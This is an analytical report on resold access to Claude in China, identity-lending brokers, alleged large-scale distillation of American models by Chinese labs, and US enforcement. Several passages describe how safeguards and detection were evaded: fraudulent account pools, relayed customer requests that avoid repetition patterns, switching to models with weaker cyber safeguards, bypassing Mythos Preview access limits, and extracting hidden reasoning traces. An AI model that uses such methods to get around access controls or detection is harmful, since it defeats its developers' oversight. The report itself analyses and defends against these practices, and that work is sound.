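Someone who buys a collection of recorded exchanges is less able to check which model wrote it, because they can't ask that model new questions. They have only the answers and the seller's word that Claude produced them. Substituting another model therefore seems likely to spoil some of the cheap, second-hand data while doing much less harm to a well-funded laboratory that tests its suppliers. Substitution makes resold access less valuable for distillation, but developers can't rely on it to protect their models.

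### Harm to users

Ordinary customers have fewer ways to protect themselves. The reseller can read the source code, business plans and personal questions they send, and they may not know who the reseller is. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the 17 services in the CISPA study. Some Chinese developers warn that leaked records could lead to fraud or blackmail.

Coding agents carry out commands on the customer's computer, so a dishonest reseller could also add a harmful command to an answer. Wu and colleagues looked for this in 3,332 answers to programming and installation requests and confirmed no cases. But four of the 20 resellers returned requests to use a software tool when the researchers had forbidden tool use, so customers can't assume that a reseller will respect such limits. The test used short, harmless requests and couldn't rule out attacks on longer jobs.

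Some customers do not get what they paid for. Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher, told Cheng that he had paid an online shop 1,250 yuan, about $190, for a Claude Max account. When he tried to sign in to the Google account that came with it, the password had already been changed. The shop offered a refund after he complained publicly, but he had not received it when Cheng wrote.

Resold models also affect people who have never used a reseller. Zhang and colleagues found the 17 services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. If a paper reports a result for GPT-5 that another model produced, other researchers may spend months trying to reproduce it. Resold models can also distort safety research. Under one attack designed to make models give harmful answers, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold versions about 0.67,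 so a researcher using a reseller would have thought Google's model safer than it was.

Developers also can't see who is using their models through resellers. If someone asks for help with a cyberattack through a transfer station, Anthropic sees only the reseller's account, which also carries requests from many other customers. Banning the account cuts off the innocent customers too, and the attacker can return through another account. Qian argues that this could also help a terrorist, whose requests might look harmless once spread over several accounts. She presents no case of this, but the concern follows from how resellers work.

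### Harm to people who lend their identities

Anthropic's identity checks have created demand for people in supported countries who will pass them on someone else's behalf. In Indonesia, Cheng found brokers who recruited people on social media and on motorcycle trips through the islands. A 24-year-old woman whom Cheng calls Victoria opened an account and bought a subscription using an email address and payment card from the brokers. She earned 16,000 rupiah (about $1), which she said was 3% of her monthly income, and never learned who would use the account.

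Azwa, a university student, estimated that she had recruited about 20 people. Each completed job paid 50,000 rupiah (about $3), of which the recruit got 30,000 and Azwa got 20,000. The shop that rented out Max accounts charged its customers $20 for an identity check. That shop may not have been the business behind Azwa's jobs, but the prices suggest that people who lend their identities get a small part of what buyers pay.

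In November 2026, the Indonesian publication Siberaman counted 28 listings from 16 online sellers offering help with Claude's checks. Prices on a comparison site started at 65 yuan, about $10. One seller offered identities from Bangladesh, the Philippines, Kenya or Indonesia, and warned that Anthropic might ban the account straight after the check, with no refund.

Some people who take these jobs know they are opening an account for someone else, but they can hardly judge the risk without knowing who will use the account or how. If it is later involved in fraud, it is in their name. Qian warns that brokers could also resell their faces and documents to people who open bank accounts or make deepfakes. Neither she nor Cheng documents a case in which this happened to someone recruited for Claude.

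The warning should be taken seriously because some of the brokers had already arranged identity checks for cryptocurrency exchanges, and one told Cheng that mostly the same people overseas did the work for Claude. A business that sells identities for several purposes may therefore already have a person's documents and contact details. Victoria received about a dollar for taking on a risk that could last for years, while the buyer mainly risked losing a month's subscription.

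## Extraction campaigns that passed the barriers

A distiller can use the same resellers and borrowed identities as an ordinary customer in China, but it needs many more accounts. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and three US security agencies between them accused eight Chinese companies of collecting American models' outputs on a large scale: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, SenseTime, StepFun, Xiaomi and Zhipu. If the accusations are true, the regional blocks, Anthropic's ownership rule and the contracts all failed to stop these companies.

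### The first disclosures

According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in a letter that users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways to reach its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, which quotes the letter, adds that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that OpenAI believed DeepSeek was using the outputs to train R1's successor.

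Later that month Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. It attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude how to handle questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors.

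Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data to train a model it had not yet released. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A switch that large and quick looks more like a team collecting the best available answers than programmers trying a new model. Google disclosed a much smaller case in the same month, with 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

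On June 10 Anthropic wrote to the two senators who lead the Senate Banking Committee and accused Alibaba of the largest extraction campaign it had yet seen. Anthropic cited more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly twice as many exchanges as the three companies in the February post combined.

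### Anthropic's September totals

In September Anthropic published much larger numbers. The table adds a daily average to each, because the periods differ so much.

| Company | Period counted (2026) | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
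| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek reached it in two weeks instead of three months. Anthropic does not say whether DeepSeek had the same pace before or after those two weeks.

The 151 million exchanges can't be added to the 28.8 million in the June letter, because both counts include May 1 to June 5. Alibaba's total from late April to the end of July is therefore between about 151 million and 180 million. Adding the counts for different companies could also count some exchanges twice, because Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and it doesn't explain how it divided that traffic.

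Not every exchange supplies an answer for a student model to copy. Zhipu sent over 3 million requests in one ten-day period, mostly for Claude to clean up data that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. It's also hard to tell how much the problem grew. DeepSeek's count rose from 150,000 in the February post to 12.1 million in two weeks of July, but Anthropic had improved its detection, so part of the rise may be activity it would have missed earlier.

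Some companies sent Claude their own customers' requests instead of inventing them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who used its models through coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, but later sent the same conversations to Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to attract foreign programmers whose sessions it could use this way.

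These customers lost control of their data. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks had links to the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and unknowingly sent it to an American company. A request to DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, as saying it "would be a large privacy scandal" if Anthropic or a competitor did this.

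Anthropic says that SenseTime bought recorded exchanges from data vendors. Qian had been unable to establish whether anyone bought such records, so SenseTime is the first named buyer, though Anthropic is the only source. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company. The reseller sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect exchanges. That is plausible, but the customers of a transfer station mostly want American models, so an ordinary reseller might offer the same selection.

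Anthropic says several of the companies also recovered hidden reasoning traces, although in one test of more than 12,000 requests, the vast majority of attempts failed.

### Exchanges per account

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. For each account, that is at most about:

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{3{,}500} \approx 857 \text{ exchanges a day}$$

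An account working at this rate sends a request every 100 seconds, day and night. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts:

$$\frac{300{,}000}{10 \times 5{,}380} \approx 5.6 \text{ exchanges a day}$$

Even if each of Moonshot's accounts was active on only one of the ten days, it would have sent about 56 requests that day, which is not unusual for a programmer. Xiaomi's campaign averaged about 13 requests per account per day.

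A limit of 500 exchanges a day would therefore have slowed Alibaba at its peak, but it would probably have missed Moonshot and Xiaomi. It would also have affected some honest customers. A coding agent sends a new request after every step, and GPT-5.6 Luna took 17 steps per task on average in the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues. At that rate, 50 tasks take 850 exchanges, which a programmer running several agents at once could reach in a day.

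A stricter limit mostly raises the number of accounts a distiller needs. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day per account, 3 million exchanges in a day would take 30,000 accounts, or 26,500 more than Alibaba used. The cheapest Chinese sellers charge roughly $10 for an identity check, so if each new account needed one, the extra cost would be about $265,000. A large technology company could afford that, but the new accounts would give Anthropic more chances to spot a shared payment card or connection.

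The content of the requests may not reveal such a campaign either. Moonshot's relayed requests came from real people with ordinary problems, so they lacked the repetition that Anthropic had described in February as typical of distillation. Anthropic also found a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

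### The joint advisory and its dates

The US government made its own accusation on September 8, shortly before Anthropic published its September totals. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". These totals are too vague to test Anthropic's. The agencies also describe different activity, since they date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, months before the campaign in Anthropic's letter.

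The part about DeepSeek contains dates that don't fit. The advisory says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after that:

| American model | Release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March to April 2025 |
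| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

DeepSeek can't have used any of these to train the original V3 or R1. It released updated versions of both during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the whole series. That would explain the models from the spring, but not GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the period the advisory covers.

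The dates also limit the agencies' argument that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's report on the original V3. Of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller relative existed early enough to contribute to V3. DeepSeek may well have distilled those, but most of the list is irrelevant to the $5.6 million.

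Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so using its outputs doesn't require getting past any barrier. It also includes GPT-3, which was years out of date by mid-2025, when the agencies say Moonshot's campaign began. The agencies seem to have collected every sign of American outputs in a company's training work without separating fraudulent access from lawful use.

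The agencies' most important claim about Moonshot is that it extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. US officials had already accused Moonshot over K3 in July. Researchers objected then that they had seen no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report doesn't clearly support the agencies' claim either. It says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the case it describes is Zhipu's. Moonshot's relayed requests went mostly to Opus.

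Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic published only selected cases and Moonshot might have obtained Fable's answers from a reseller's records or through a cloud company without Anthropic noticing. Still, Anthropic is best placed to know who distilled Fable and had strong reason to mention Moonshot if it could, so the claim about K3 should count as unproven.

### What supports the accusations

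Anthropic has published totals, periods, numbers of accounts and descriptions of what each company wanted, but not the records behind them. The same September report lists web domains and an IP address for a network of fake dating apps, which other companies can look for, but it lists nothing similar for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold such details, since publishing them might show the distillers how they were detected, but without them outsiders can't check the counts.

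Linking 5,000 accounts to each other is easier than identifying who is behind them. In February Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it used metadata and technical evidence, then compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. Timing alone would be weak evidence, since most AI companies release a model every few months. A match with named employees is much stronger evidence if Anthropic has read the metadata correctly.

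The relayed requests may be the best evidence. If a customer's question to Kimi arrives at Anthropic, someone must have forwarded it. Moonshot is the obvious suspect, but Anthropic would need to rule out an intermediary, since many people use Chinese models through services that pass requests on. Moonshot customers who saved Kimi's answers from that period could help settle this by comparing the style of those answers with Claude's, much as the CISPA audit compared resold models with genuine ones.

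OpenAI's letter gives some independent support for the case against DeepSeek, because OpenAI was monitoring its own accounts. The advisory adds less than it seems to. Five of the six companies it names also appear in Anthropic's disclosures, but Anthropic had been sharing its technical findings with the authorities since at least February, and the agencies reveal little about how they reached their conclusions. They may have had their own intelligence or partly repeated what American developers told them.

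The accusers also have interests at stake. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to penalise the laboratories and close loopholes in the controls on advanced chips. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It has little incentive to publish the lowest reasonable count, but that doesn't make its figures false, and inventing a campaign would be a serious risk for a company about to face investors.

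The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it reported on the June letter. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests made outside business hours. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond about the advisory. None of these companies has offered an innocent explanation for the traffic in these reports, though their silence isn't an admission, especially since they could face American penalties.

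China's Foreign Ministry answered instead, calling the advisory's accusations unfounded and crediting China's progress to its own technological strength. The Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, and accused Washington of double standards because American companies have said they distil Chinese models.

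The ministry is right that American companies distil too, but this doesn't answer the main charge. The advisory calls distillation legitimate and objects to how Chinese companies got access. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so an American company can distil them without a false name or a stolen card. The ministry's reply would be a better answer to the agencies' inclusion of gpt-oss-20b, which is also open-weight.

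*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article on the June letter, quotes Tian Feng as saying that Anthropic was kicking away the ladder to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. He was hardly a disinterested expert, though that doesn't refute his argument.

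Several of the named companies very likely ran large extraction campaigns. The exact totals are less certain, and the advisory's lists were compiled too carelessly to show which American model helped train which Chinese one.

### Linking accounts and sharing warnings

A developer that bans accounts one by one gives the distiller time to replace them. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation and then close them all at once. This doesn't always work. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In a case unrelated to distillation, a service that gave virologists in unsupported regions access to Claude was running again within days of a ban.

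Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs trained to recognise requests that look like extraction. When it is confident that a group of requests belongs to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It strengthened these classifiers when it launched Fable 5.

The difficulty is that distillers are rare among a developer's customers. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. A classifier catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 honest accounts. It flags 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so the share of flagged accounts that really belong to distillers is:

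$$\frac{950}{950 + 9{,}990} \approx 9\%$$

The developer could instead act only on flagged accounts that share a payment method or connection with other flagged accounts. If 95% of the flagged distillers do, but only 1% of the flagged honest customers, about 900 distillers and 100 honest customers remain, which raises the share of distillers to 90%. Linking accounts spares nearly all the flagged honest customers but misses about 50 more distillers. The gain is smaller if the same honest customers tend to trigger both tests, such as a company whose many accounts run automated jobs from one office.

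Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs that the agencies recommend watching for: use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, sudden changes in identifying data, and groups of accounts that behave alike. The first two signs fit Alibaba's peak much better than Moonshot's six requests a day.

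Developers can understand some campaigns only by sharing what they see. Zhipu collected answers to cybersecurity problems from another American developer's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Anthropic saw the grading, while the other developer saw the questions. Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation. Anthropic says antitrust rules, which limit cooperation between competitors, still make this harder, and it has asked Congress to help. The agencies want cloud companies and aggregators to take part too, because distillers spread their requests across several suppliers and switch automatically when one blocks them.

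Stronger monitoring makes access harder for legitimate users. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, says that American companies have had mixed success against misuse such as cyberattacks and scams, and have to balance prevention against easy access. Distillation involves the same trade-off. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups because it found that fraudsters often exploited those programmes.

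### Secretly altered answers

The agencies also advise developers to give suspected distillers worse training data without telling them. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, calls this the most striking recommendation in the advisory.

According to Help Net Security, a developer can vary the style of its answers to a suspected distiller, limit the depth of the reasoning, reach correct conclusions by different routes, or quietly send the requests to a weaker model. Once it has confirmed the distillation, it can alter the answers themselves. The advisory's summary is less careful and recommends subtle changes for "suspected" attempts, while Hsiao describes the measure as one for requests judged malicious with high confidence. The difference matters because, in the example above, a classifier alone would be wrong about 91% of the accounts it flagged.

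This approach has an advantage over a ban. A banned laboratory knows it needs new accounts and can often get them the same day, while one that doesn't notice the change may spend weeks training a model on poor data.

A distiller is better placed than an honest customer to notice these countermeasures. The agencies themselves say that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect them. A large laboratory can check its answers every day with a test like the one Wu and colleagues used on resellers, and it can discard programs that fail automatic tests. A small firm that a classifier has flagged by mistake has no reason to suspect countermeasures.

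Suppose a firm uses Claude overnight to check thousands of engineering reports. Its steady, repetitive traffic looks like distillation, so the developer sends it to a weaker model. The firm pays for the stronger model and gets worse answers, as customers of a dishonest reseller do. If the developer also alters the answers, the firm may miss a fault in a bridge. If the developer had refused the requests instead, the firm would have known something was wrong and could have appealed.

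Secret changes could mislead researchers as well. Safety testers, like distillers, send many similar requests and may ask a model to explain its reasoning. The agencies therefore say that developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when the model they are using changes. A developer can tell the evaluators it knows, but not an independent researcher with an ordinary account.

Adding noise to all answers would avoid singling anyone out. The agencies suggest one version, differential privacy, which adds controlled random changes to a model's outputs, but stronger protection can make the model less accurate for everyone. Blocking the request seems the better default. Altering answers is easier to defend when the developer has linked the accounts to a particular laboratory through several independent signs, and the changes should then make the answers less useful for training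 without making them unsafe to rely on. Anthropic said in February that it was working on safeguards of this sort that would not make Claude worse for legitimate customers.

### Fable and Mythos

Zhipu tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, before releasing its own GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards against harmful cyber work spoiled the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

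Zhipu had evidently got past the regional block and the ownership rule. It failed because Fable restricts its help with certain cyber tasks for all users, so a false identity didn't help. A safeguard like this protects only the skills it covers, and it can hinder honest security researchers. The case also shows the limits of one company acting alone, since Zhipu could turn to a competitor and to one of Anthropic's older models.

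Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the general public. It distributed Mythos Preview to roughly forty vetted partners in April 2026. With so few customers, Anthropic can know each one, and a reseller can't hide among millions of other accounts.

According to AI Central's *A week of new models*, a small private group got around the access limits on Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group reached the model through a supplier's systems, reportedly with a contractor's credentials. Security Management also reported Anthropic's investigation. Neither account describes the group as distilling the model, but a distiller could try the same route. Anthropic can report only the attempts it notices.

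Keeping a model from the public also means giving up most of the revenue from it, so a developer can't protect all its products this way. A distiller may also be able to approach a restricted model's abilities by training on a public one. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's June letter accused Alibaba of trying to bring Qwen closer to Mythos Preview by distilling other Claude models. Anthropic says its own experiments found that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. It hasn't published those experiments in enough detail for others to judge the size of the effect.

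## US government enforcement and China's response

Anthropic and OpenAI can close a distiller's accounts, but they lack the US government's legal powers to freeze the distiller's money, cut it off from other suppliers or prosecute its staff. By early December 2026 the government had publicly accused several Chinese companies of distillation and advised developers on how to protect themselves, but it doesn't appear to have penalised any company for it.

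### What a government can add

A distiller that loses its accounts can usually open new ones, so it risks little by trying. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, published in March 2026, argues that only government penalties can change this and explains which penalties the law allows.

The quickest enforcement option is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company American goods, software or technology, and Commerce can decide in advance to refuse most applications. To list a company, Commerce needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company acts against American security or foreign policy interests. But listed Chinese companies have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks, and they can rent computing power abroad. Commerce listed Zhipu in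 January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic says Zhipu was distilling Claude about 18 months later, so the listing evidently didn't stop it.

Sanctions under a 1977 emergency powers law are harsher. The President can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. The freeze also covers any company that the sanctioned company owns at least half of. The President could sanction individual engineers or the operators of resale networks without first sanctioning the laboratory they worked for.

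Prosecutors could bring charges under hacking or trade secret laws. Just Security considers hacking law the better fit because the distillers used false credentials, but notes that charges against people in China would be hard to enforce. Charges would be easier to enforce against an account supplier in a country that extradites suspects to the United States.

Intelligence agencies may also learn things that a developer can't see in its own logs. In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of accessing American models. Anthropic could see Moonshot's requests to Claude, but not the whole platform or its use of other developers' models.

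### The April memorandum

On April 23, 2026, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of distilling American models in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". Defense One (2026) noted that the memo named no companies.

According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the administration planned to share information about distillation attempts with American developers, help them coordinate their defences, and work with them on best practices. It said only that it would "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, and did not commit to punishing anyone.

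President Trump was about to visit Beijing, which may explain the caution. O'Brien reports in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* that Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, thought the government could help developers share information. But Chan also thought Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before the trip.

The administration did act on the parts that carried little diplomatic risk. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says that on April 24 the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In June Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies, in another memorandum (NSPM-11), to protect American models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt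 AI faster*. In September the security agencies gave developers the promised advice on detection in a joint advisory.

Antitrust law has made it harder for developers to coordinate. According to an article in Just Security, a court would probably accept narrow information sharing, such as a list of suspicious accounts, but cautious lawyers will limit it without official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued such guidance on sharing information about cyber threats in 2014, and Congress put it into law the next year. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group to which the article's author belongs, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation.

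The 2015 cyber sharing law expires on December 11, 2026, and the House has voted to extend it to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Congress could add protection for sharing information about distillation when it renews the law.

### Bills in Congress

The main bill is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026. It would require the government to identify foreign distillers and their account suppliers, then consider penalties.

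In the original text, a "model extraction attack" means taking a closed model's capabilities, without authorisation, to train or improve another model. The distiller must also have evaded an access restriction, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms that specifically forbid such training. Under the last condition, a distiller could be covered even if it gave its real name. For example, if Tencent's Singapore subsidiary openly bought access to GPT and trained a competing model on the answers, breaching OpenAI's terms could be enough.

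The bill applies only to foreigners, so it would not cover xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models. It could cover a French start-up that trained on Claude's answers in breach of contract, because the bill's list of "entities of concern" includes any foreign company that carries out an extraction attack, not just Chinese and Russian ones. Distilling an open-weight model such as gpt-oss would not count as an extraction attack.

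Recorded exchanges are harder to classify because the definition refers to "querying" the model, and a laboratory that buys a finished dataset has not queried it. If SenseTime bought such a dataset, as Anthropic alleges, it could argue that the bill doesn't apply.

The bill's term for resellers, "fraudulent account network provider", covers foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to customers whom a developer's location restrictions would exclude. A transfer station in Beijing would normally qualify. A reseller that supplied Claude only to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore might not, because Anthropic excludes those customers for their ownership, not their location. The bill exempts services whose only function is to hide a user's location to support free expression, which should protect ordinary VPNs.

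The government would have 180 days to identify the companies and another 30 to report to Congress. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the first findings would be due at the end of June. Officials would then vote on adding the companies to the Entity List, and the President could impose emergency sanctions but would not have to. Just Security defends this discretion because a President who can delay or withdraw a penalty can use it to bargain. But the threat works only if Chinese companies believe the President might carry it out.

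The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which lists no vote by the full House or Senate. Just Security reported that supporters might instead attach the bill to the annual defence bill. The House has passed its version of the defence bill, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July, and debate there had still not begun by early November.

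A newer bill, which would create no penalties, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* points out that the bill sets a deadline for publishing the standards once they are written, but none for writing them. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), Pat Harrigan, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that by distilling American models, Chinese developers can stay six to 12 months behind American ones for 5% to 10% of the cost.

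The government has moved faster on remote access to chips, which Commerce could restrict by regulation. This also affects distillers, who need chips to train their student models. A rule that took effect on November 19 covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some that already do so must get permission by February 17, 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Commerce can apply the rule without proving that a company distilled anything.

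### The postponed blacklist

In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. According to Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, the reason for listing DeepSeek was its alleged support for China's military and intelligence services. The delay therefore suggests that officials would hesitate to punish a prominent Chinese company even for something they considered worse than distillation, and doesn't show that they thought distillation too minor to punish.

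The threats returned a month later. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign companies for stealing American technology through distillation, according to the Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. He said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is usually a pattern that a developer deliberately hides in its model's outputs, but Bessent may only have meant that the models' answers looked alike. The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, but he did not say what the consequences would be.

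Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that the US refused to negotiate over export controls that concern national security, and that the two countries agreed to begin a dialogue on AI risks. By mid-October, the Commerce Department had still not listed any company over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

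On November 23, Commerce blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, Apex Enterprise Solutions, and six companies in Southeast Asia, most of them connected to the cloud business Megaspeed. These were its first additions to the list since October 2025, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*, so it had listed none of the companies from the June plan before then. Commerce acted because of a risk that the seven companies would divert advanced chips, not because of distillation. Alibaba told Bloomberg that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would challenge the decision, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

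Chips may make for an easier case because a missing server is a physical object with a buyer and an address, while someone can copy model answers without leaving any public record. Alibaba has also shown that it will fight a blacklisting in court. In late October a federal judge blocked some of the restrictions that followed from the Pentagon labelling it a Chinese military company, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

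### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's most drastic restriction on access to AI models applied to an American company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction covered access from other countries and by foreign nationals inside the United States. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the letter was of the "is-informed" type, which Commerce uses to tell a specific company that it needs a licence.

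The letter followed the discovery of jailbreaks. Officials were worried about what the models could do, especially in cybersecurity, rather than about distillation.

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. An API request doesn't show the user's nationality, so Anthropic couldn't reliably tell an American from a foreign colleague in the same office. To keep serving Americans, it would have needed to check the citizenship of every user, including everyone using a company's shared account.

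The controls also exposed a legal problem. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for when to use it. A company in Germany that builds its product on Claude can read Anthropic's regional policy before signing a contract, but it couldn't have learned from a private letter to Anthropic what would cause the government to cut off its access, or for how long.

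Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, the cybersecurity writer Uren (2026) judged that the controls would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because nearly everyone lost access. A reseller can't sell access to a model that its own accounts can't reach. Distillers could still have used answers they had already collected, though, and other strong models remained on sale.

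The shutdown also makes the accusation against Moonshot a little harder to believe. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Fable's return. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts already doubted that such a new model could have been the main source of K3's abilities. Moonshot could still have collected some answers before June 12 or used Fable for the last stage of training, which takes far less time than building a model from scratch.

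### Whether to pursue the resellers

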